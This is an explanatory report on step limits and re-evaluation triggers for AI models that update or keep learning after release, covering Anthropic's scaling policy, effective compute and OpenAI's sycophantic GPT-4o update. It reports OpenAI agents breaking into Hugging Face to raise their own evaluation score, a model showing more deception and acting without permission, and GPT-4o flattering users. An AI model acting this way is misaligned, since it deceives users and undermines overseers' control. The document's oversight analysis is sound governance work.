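# Step limits for AI models that are updated continuously or keep learning after release

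## What a step limit is and why continuous updating removes the generation

A step limit is a rule that an AI developer may not go more than a stated amount beyond the last model that evaluators thoroughly tested and accepted. The developer may go further only after evaluators have tested and accepted the next model. Step limits belong to a wider group of proposals for pacing AI development. Calls for a pause date back at least to 2023, and during 2026 the leaders of the largest American AI companies began to propose limits of their own.

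Every version of a step limit needs two things to compare. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the obvious pair has been the new model and the one before it. Such a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which change during training and then stay fixed until the company trains the model again. A generation is a separately trained and released model that people can compare with its predecessor. A step is the change between two points of comparison, either in what a model can do (its capabilities) or in what it tends to do (its propensities). Step limits become harder to apply when a product changes without passing through generations, which already happens in several ways.

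### Why keep steps small

One argument is that what a developer learns about making one model safe helps with the next only to the extent that the two are similar. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as his reason for having seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He thinks the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently in the world, and he compares studying them for alignment lessons to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones to teach something. The analogy gives a reason to expect lessons to fail across a large gap between models, but it doesn't show that they hold across a small one. That further claim depends on measuring the gap by the properties that make a model dangerous.

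The other argument is that small steps give developers time to notice failures. In mid-2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their own score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels". The breach did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about the same misalignment in a more capable swarm of agents. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. If steps are small, a developer has a better chance of first seeing a fault like this in a system too weak to do much harm.

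The speed of progress matters to how such a rule is written, because if tests come at fixed intervals, doubling the pace doubles the change between them. Tom Davidson, in *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, guessed that better software had driven about half of the previous five years' progress, and warned that software progress might run ten times faster once AI could fully automate AI research. Progress has sped up since then, though by nothing close to ten times. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speed-up coming from AI's help.

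### A limit stops work, a trigger orders a test

A step limit differs from a re-evaluation trigger, which only sets when somebody must test a system again, for instance after six months or after a change of a certain size. A trigger alone doesn't require the developer to wait for the result or act on a bad one. Under a step limit, the developer can't proceed until the result is in and acceptable.

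The clearest recent proposal for a limit is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who wants the leading companies to adopt a common measure of progress. In the key passage, which Davidmanheim (2026) highlights in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, developers would commit to a first limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. The proposal has all the parts of a step limit: a quantity, a threshold, and a condition for crossing it.

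In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists "speed limits" on AI that improves itself among five principles for legislation. His company, Anthropic, has adopted a modest speed limit of its own and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Safety and security work is exempt from the wait, as Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. As described, the rule is neither a trigger nor a step limit, because it requires no test and the wait ends after 14 days regardless of what anyone has found.

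Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei says the company will extend the delay if safety progress falls short. However, Anthropic judges that progress itself. ABC News reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops for a test while its rivals carry on can lose much of its lead, which is why most of these proposals would set limits that bind everyone.

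### What the frozen snapshot does

A test result applies to an AI product because the company freezes the model before testing and releases it unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After training the model, the company freezes it by no longer changing its weights. This leaves a snapshot, one fixed set of weights that the company can identify, store and test again. Evaluators, perhaps at a government institute, test that snapshot and write a report. The company then releases the same snapshot to customers.

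Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, make this precise. They write a system's response to an input *x* as a draw from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is the system's internal state: its weights, its stored memories, the earlier turns of the conversation. In a frozen system *z* never moves from its value at release, so the distribution depends on *x* and nothing else. Two people who ask the same question may still get different answers, because the draw is random, but they draw from the same distribution, and so did the evaluators. That is the whole warrant for applying a laboratory result to a customer months later. (Whether the tests were any good is a separate matter.)

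Snapshots also make a step measurable. A company that has kept the old weights can run the same tests on both versions and compare the scores, including tests devised later. A company can also decide not to release a snapshot. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, and *Last Week in AI #345* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes this to internal testers finding more deception and a tendency to go ahead without asking permission.

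### Three ways to lose the generation

In the mildest case, the provider updates a model without announcing it. Customers usually reach a model through an alias, a stable name that the provider can point at a different snapshot at any time. There may still be an orderly series of frozen, tested versions behind the alias, but only the provider can see where one generation ends and the next begins. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay describes this orderly sequence but says only that today's model might be identical to yesterday's, because companies disclose little about how often they update.

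Fine-tuning also breaks the series of generations, because one tested generation can have any number of fine-tuned versions that its evaluators never see. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further, on a smaller body of data, so that it suits a particular job. Customers can do this through a provider's service, and anyone can do it with a model whose weights are free to download. Developers do test some fine-tuned versions before release, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, but they have to guess what users will do. The fine-tuned versions can differ a good deal from the original. Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, mentions a researcher who turned gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages.

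In both of these cases somebody decides to make a change, and that decision at least marks a date. Continual learning removes the date as well. The system adapts to its own experience while people use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels according to where the adaptation sits:

- Within a conversation. Someone planning a dinner tells a chatbot that one guest can't eat nuts, and the later suggestions take account of it. When the session ends, the adaptation goes with it.
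- In stored memory. ChatGPT greets a returning user by name because it saved the name in an earlier session. The weights are the same as before, but the system now has a file to consult.
- In the weights. The Oxford Martin essay imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months it is a different model from the one that passed the tests.

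Researchers disagree about what counts as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay reserves the term for changes to the weights, because a company can delete a harmful document from a memory store but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. Chan counts in-context learning and fine-tuning as weak forms that already exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues include memory but exclude fine-tuning, because it is a one-off act rather than continuous adaptation. For a step limit, the broad definition is safer. If a rule covered only weights, an assistant could spend a year filling its memory with one user's habits and instructions without registering a step, even though its *z*, and with it the distribution of its answers, had moved far from what evaluators saw.

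Weight-level learning still raises the most serious problem. CodeBot's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights that its users keep changing. If the model learns from user satisfaction, and most people who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason, it will learn to give way to argument even if nobody attacks it. CodeBot is a thought experiment. According to the Oxford Martin essay, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models as of January 2026 and was still some way off. That estimate applies only to learning in the weights; learning at the other two levels is already a common feature of commercial products.

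If evaluators treated every update as a new generation, they could have far too many versions to test. Chan asks how many models there will be, how often they will update and by how much, and describes a scenario in which each Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues also say that testing after every update is infeasible for any system that adapts often and separately for each user. They propose studying the paths such a system can take instead.

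Ordinary releases are also getting closer together. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Last Week in AI counts five new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in about the same week. These are still named, dated versions, so a step limit could apply to them. But any evaluation of GPT-6 Sol that began on its release and took more than a week would have ended after GPT-6.1 Sol came out.

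### Four choices

Anyone who writes a step limit must choose what to measure. Pachocki favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens (word fragments) in a text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If those losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between roughly 0.70 and 0.68.

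A single number like this is attractive, but it has two weaknesses. Davidmanheim objects that companies cut text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a whole file equally well while the second splits it into 30 per cent more tokens. If the first has a loss of 0.90, the second has a loss of 0.69, which puts it inside Pachocki's window even though the two are equally able. Measuring loss per character would fix this. The more serious weakness is that perplexity misses gains from later training. The Rupture Brief reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki with figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. The difference came from training after the point where perplexity is a meaningful measure. Measured by perplexity, the step between them was zero, and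 so would be every step a system takes after release. Pachocki does allow for "other measurements" beside perplexity, and a limit on a system that keeps learning would have to rely almost entirely on those.

The rule must also specify whether each new version is compared with the previous one or with an anchor, a fully evaluated version that stays fixed through later updates. Comparison with the previous version is natural when generations are few and far apart, but many small changes can each pass and still add up to a large one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay leans towards an anchor. It suggests "drift bounds", which would keep a deployed model within some measurable distance of its evaluated state, but says nobody has fully developed the idea.

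Without generations, something else has to trigger a new test, such as a change of a given size, the passing of time, a release, or an alarm from a monitor. The size of the change is the most relevant trigger but also the most awkward, because the developer must keep measuring the system to know when a full test is due. Chan and the Oxford Martin essay both point out that when a system learns from use, frequent tests become part of the experience it learns from, so it may get better at passing them without getting any safer. Some designs would also use the alarm to stop the learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues, for example, suggest circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when monitors can no longer predict where it is heading.

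Last, someone has to be able to check whether a company is keeping to the limit. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan also complained that each company measures its loss figures on its own codebase, so their scales cannot be compared. Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's measurement either, because its test code is internal. Amodei proposes that evaluators from outside organisations work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do, and examine training processes as well as finished models. These evaluators could see which snapshot an alias points to, but they would struggle to track what customers do to a model on their own machines.

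## Company safety policies that set re-evaluation by compute or by calendar

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for keeping the company's models from causing a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to retest its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. The company has since revised the policy eight times. It has dropped the fourfold rule and now uses the calendar to schedule published reports. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, according to Anthropic (2026).

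### Effective compute

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. On its own it is a poor guide to the model's ability, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. Effective compute corrects for these improvements. Anthropic defined it in 2023 as roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved.

To estimate the step between an old model and a new one, researchers can train models of different sizes with one baseline method and plot how performance improves with compute. They then test the new model and read off the curve how much compute the baseline method would have needed to match it. If *L*(*C*) is the loss the baseline method reaches with compute *C*, and the old and new models have losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the step is *K* = *L*⁻¹(ℓ₂) / *L*⁻¹(ℓ₁). A company that doubles its training compute and also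 finds a method twice as efficient has taken a fourfold step.

A model's effective compute depends on the test used to measure it. In 2023, Anthropic's example was the loss on a set of test data. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to dangerous abilities, in fields such as coding and science, and called the choice of method an open research question. It would test the pretrained model, before fine-tuning and other later stages. Like Pachocki's perplexity, effective compute would therefore miss gains from those stages and show almost no difference between GPT-4o and o1.

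### The first version: a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before it trained such a model. Stopping training before a model reached level 3 was difficult, because training comes in large blocks and serious tests are slow.

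Anthropic combined a test interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to set its warning tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Evaluators would run the tests each time effective compute had grown fourfold. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the warning at one test, and by the next its effective compute has reached about two-thirds of the dangerous level. That leaves room for a further 1.5-fold increase while the evaluators finish their work. If a model triggered the warning and the security for the next level wasn't ready, Anthropic had to pause training.

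The interval also applied during training, because one training run can cover several steps. Suppose a company spends 100 days training a model with ten times the effective compute of the last one it tested, adding the same amount each day. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 10 and reaches four times that amount on day 40. In the worst case, it becomes dangerous on day 60, at six times, so the evaluators have 20 days from the fourfold point.

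The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Even a frozen model can become more capable in practice, because people find better ways to prompt it or give it better software to work with. If a model already on sale turned out to reach the next level, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The definition of level 3 also included capabilities that someone could add to a model for less than 1 per cent of its original training cost. Evaluators therefore had to consider both a snapshot and the fine-tuned versions that could be made from it within that budget.

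The first version of Anthropic's policy required a test after each fourfold rise in compute, but training could continue during the test and had to stop only if the result was bad. The policy therefore did not set a step limit in the strict sense. Anthropic thought that models at higher levels might need tests after every twofold rise.

### The second version: six months and no fixed buffer

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own safety policy and found that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had used the extra time to get better performance out of the models, which makes the test more realistic. The company concluded that a three-month cycle led to rushed work and extended the interval to six months, which doubled the time that post-training gains could build up between full tests.

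The more important finding was that, in one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and it said that current techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it dropped the sixfold figure from the policy. However, the case for a fourfold interval had depended on the buffer. If the true buffer in that area was only threefold, a model could have passed one test and exceeded the dangerous level before the next.

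Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, divided testing into two stages. In a quick first stage, staff would check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two things would make it so:

- a rise of at least fourfold in effective compute, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to risk
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results out of a model

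A model that met neither condition needed no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, ordered them. Anthropic explained that it used six months of calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric for those improvements.

Anthropic sensibly compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, which might be several releases back. If a company releases three models after a full assessment, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step looks large. But the third model has 4.1 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed one, so it would get a full assessment. Each full assessment set a new reference point.

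Version 2.2 also contained a true step limit, in a footnote. If a model came out just below a danger threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict further training to less than the default fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. A stricter limit applied once a model needed level 3 security that Anthropic did not yet have. The company would then not train any other model of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as having at least as much effective compute. Both limits applied only near a threshold, so a model far below one could keep growing subject only to tests.

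### The third version: Risk Reports

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced the fourfold trigger with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models together and describes what they can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. A new release gets a system card, the technical document published with a model, rather than its own Risk Report.

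Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called for an extra published discussion between Risk Reports in two cases. The first was when Anthropic publicly released a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report. The second was when Anthropic determined that a model used only by its staff could pose significant risks beyond those of the models in earlier reports. In the second case, it had 30 days from that determination to publish. Any internal model that it used for large-scale, fully autonomous research would automatically fall under the second case.

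This second rule fills a gap in release-based rules, since a model can do a great deal inside a company before any customer sees it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model, one of them already in heavy use by its staff, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic called the stronger one a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller leap than an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The policy leaves unclear whether a noticeable improvement counts as a significant one. The 30 days also start only when the company makes its own determination, which has no deadline.

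Anthropic changed the rules for these off-cycle updates in version 3.3, in May 2026, but said in the changelog only that the new version "refines" them. The new wording appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. It probably dates from May, because the list of changes for July doesn't mention these rules. The wording differs from version 3.1 in two main ways.

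The first is the reference point. Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other document. Suppose the same three releases, each 1.6 times beyond the last, each come with a system card that analyses those risks. Under version 3.1, the third release would be 4.1 times beyond the latest Risk Report. Under the new wording, it is 1.6 times beyond the second release, and Anthropic could reasonably find that none of the three is a significant step. The public would still have three system cards, but Anthropic would not have to consider the full 4.1-fold difference before the next scheduled report.

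The trigger also covers fewer risks than before. For internal models, it used to cover every risk with a threshold in the policy, including chemical and biological weapons. It now covers only misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and AI that automates research. For public releases, it covers those two risks and chemical and biological weapons.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also introduced a coverage date, which may fall up to 30 days before a report comes out. The report is complete as of that date, and later information is optional. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

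One of Anthropic's side commitments uses a fixed baseline. When the company released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Because the baseline stays the same, a series of small improvements still triggers a report once they add up to a clear gain. But once every new frontier model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, they all need a report, and the comparison no longer distinguishes large steps from small ones.

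### How far a model can move between tests

A footnote in version 3.1 makes it possible to compare compute and calendar triggers. In it, Anthropic uses illustrative numbers, not estimates, to explain what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean. If training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute rises ninefold. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, so effective compute rises 81-fold (9 × 9).

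If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of *G* each year, it grows by a factor of *G*^(*t*/12) in *t* months and takes 12 × ln *k* / ln *G* months to grow *k*-fold.

| | Normal rate (9x a year) | Double rate (81x a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Step after three months | 1.7x | 3x |
| Step after six months | 3x | 9x |
| Time to a twofold rise | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Time to a fourfold rise | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |

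When progress doubles in speed, a compute trigger makes tests twice as frequent and keeps the step between them the same size, while a calendar trigger keeps the same schedule and the step is squared. The second version of the policy had both triggers and required a test at whichever came first. At the normal rate, the six-month rule applies first, after a threefold step. At double that rate, the fourfold rule applies first, after 3.8 months. As long as someone is measuring the increase, the step between tests never exceeds fourfold.

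Without the fourfold rule, a six-month interval allows a ninefold step in effective compute at the double rate. Because of the coverage date, the information in the last Risk Report can be seven months old just before a new one appears. In that time, effective compute grows 3.6-fold at the normal rate and 13-fold at the double rate. Anthropic may publish more often than every six months. It may also publish an off-cycle update, but that depends on its own judgement that a step is significant.

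Real progress is less steady than this. A company may release nothing for months and then release a much larger model, so the calendar interval is a poor guide to the size of the step. The doubled rate is still plausible. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic lends it some support, although that estimate was not of effective compute.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, AI has reached the threshold for automated research if progress runs at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations, and if automation is a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. The test therefore measures the pace of progress across a series of models, which requires the models to come in generations.

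### What each trigger misses

A compute trigger misses any change that adds ability with little training. If compute is counted in raw operations, a company could fine-tune a model 300 times, using 1 per cent of the original training compute each time, before the total reached four times the original. Experiments have shown that far less training than this can change a model's behaviour widely. Better tools and a growing memory store need no training. Laws that rely on compute thresholds have the same problem. Effective compute also does not measure propensities. A model that has learned to flatter its users, or to go ahead without permission, may have exactly the same loss as before.

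Compute can also be a misleading measure of risk when training uses a lot of it. A fixed compute interval works best if abilities grow smoothly, so that each fourfold rise in compute carries about the same risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

A calendar trigger eventually catches all these kinds of change, provided the evaluators test for them. It is the easiest trigger to apply to a product that changes all the time, because it doesn't require measuring the step or agreeing on what counts as a new model. On the coverage date, Anthropic has to account for whatever it is running. But six months is long enough for a system that learns in use to become a very different system, as in the CodeBot thought experiment. A calendar trigger also wastes effort on systems that have hardly changed.

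A trigger based on judgement can in principle respond to any change, including one in propensities that nobody thought to put in a formula. It fails when the people in charge do not notice a change or have reasons not to call it significant. Version 3.4 is also awkward for continuous updates because its trigger for public models applies when Anthropic publicly deploys "a model", which leaves open whether a small update to a model already on sale counts as a deployment. Anthropic might release a long run of such updates without any of them prompting it to ask whether the total change has become significant.

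Some important changes happen outside the model. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its bioweapons classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the gap at 11 months and notes that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. No capability-based trigger would have fired, because the models had not become more capable. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its scheduled report because each report must describe how its safeguards have departed from those described in the last one. But the gap was longer than any interval in any version of the policy, and Anthropic had not caught it in the February report.

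### Judgement or fixed numbers

Anthropic's main argument for giving up fixed numbers is that they implied more precision than its tests could provide. When it introduced the third version of its policy, it reported that its models had come close to some of the danger thresholds and that it often could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

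Any step limit is hard to apply if a decisive test takes longer than the company needs to take another step, because either development waits for the result or the result describes a model that is already out of date. In 2023 Anthropic committed to waiting if a model triggered its warning tests. By 2026 it no longer made a general promise to wait, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has adequate safety measures, and it has not yet matched them. It remains free to pause in other cases.

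These two arguments are separate, and only the first is about numbers. Competition is a reason for a company not to stop alone, but it doesn't justify giving up measurement or leaving out of its policy the size of step that would require a new analysis.

Critics doubt that a company should make these judgements about itself. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to Amodei's first essay on pacing, not to the scaling policy, but its objection also applies here. Karpf argues that technology companies pursue profit unless regulation changes their incentives, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for restraint. Such a company has a strong interest in finding that its latest model is not significantly more capable than the last. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, warning in the policy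 that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In February it said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic has added some checks. At least 200 employees see the full text of each Risk Report. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to order an outside review. A review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that outsiders could not assess its conclusions. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions are right. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who would be better placed to question a decision that a step was too small to report.

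The critics are right that something was lost, although the old numbers gave outsiders less protection than they seemed to. Anthropic measured effective compute on its own data, by a method it was still working out, and nobody outside the company could have shown that it had risen fourfold. The number did set a point at which staff had to run a full assessment whether or not anyone was worried. Even an unreliable measure can be good enough for that purpose, though it is a poor reason to skip a test. The second version of the policy kept that minimum and let the Responsible Scaling Officer order further tests at any time, so Anthropic could already use judgement without giving up the number.

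## Updating a live product: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Cursor's coding models

The safety policies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI deal mainly with abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Most chatbot updates fall far short of that level, so the company relies on its ordinary product tests to decide whether to release them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in automated tests and a user trial, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within five days. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its models much more often. It trains them on what its users have just done and can release a new version several times a day.

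### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model kept the name GPT-4o through all of them. Developers could use an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, to get the newest version. In March 2025, OpenAI pointed that alias at a new snapshot and planned to bring the same improvements to a dated version some weeks later, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

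Each update involved fresh post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

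The weights of these signals can matter as much as the signals themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 0.3 points lower on user approval. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer leads by 0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.3*w* = 0.2 − 0.5*w*, which falls to zero at *w* = 0.4. Training would therefore favour honesty at a weight of 0.35 and flattery at 0.45, even though the two recipes look similar.

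OpenAI thinks something like this happened in April. The update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a shorter account three days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

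Another experiment shows that the effect grows with the weight given to user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot partly on a signal that predicted which messages would get a "Love" reaction from users. Many messages that had received one were affectionate goodbyes. The share of responses containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent in the original model to 2.0 per cent with a moderate weight on the signal and 2.8 per cent with a heavy one. Only the heavily weighted model began to say it over and over. The researchers found that testing several weights was an effective way to limit the problem, but this works only if someone is looking for the unwanted habit.

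### The tests it passed and the test that didn't exist

OpenAI ran automated tests of each candidate update's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, which could block a release but mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which the company informally called a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing model.

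The April candidate did well on automated tests, and users in the trial liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful. The winner, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

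Accounts of the expert testers differ. OpenAI says that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more worried about tone and style, and that hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI relied on its good metrics despite people's warnings.

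OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not turned that research into a test that new versions had to pass. Sycophancy was a known risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's own Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

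The A/B test was also a poor substitute, because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had already used to reward the model in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as a grader that checked the answers for flattery whether or not users enjoyed it.

A compute trigger like Anthropic's old fourfold rule would not have helped either, because the update used little compute compared with the original training and mainly changed the model's propensities.

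### Withdrawing one version and keeping another

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its release notes, it described better problem-solving, better timing in saving memories and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, but did not mention the new reward signal. Users complained at once. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

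By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started replacing the model with the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. The bad version was live for about five days in a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week.

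A rollback also brings back any faults in the version it restores. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the versions that had made ChatGPT sycophantic. Sam Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The release notes list no retrained GPT-4o between the rollback and the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August, so the March version, with an adjusted system prompt, probably stayed in place until then. If so, the milder sycophancy lasted more than four months.

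The consequences of that are hard to measure. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases don't show how much the March version contributed, since some users might have had a crisis with any chatbot. But OpenAI had received strange emails about the chatbot as early as March, and it was not then searching conversations for signs of distress.

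OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later reported that the last GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a new test for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Part of that gain could come from GPT-5 learning to avoid what the grader penalised, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training it. Early trials with real users are better evidence. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones, so it had been three to four times as common in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored.

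### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if they were hard to quantify and the A/B test looked good. It would add a test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. The company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

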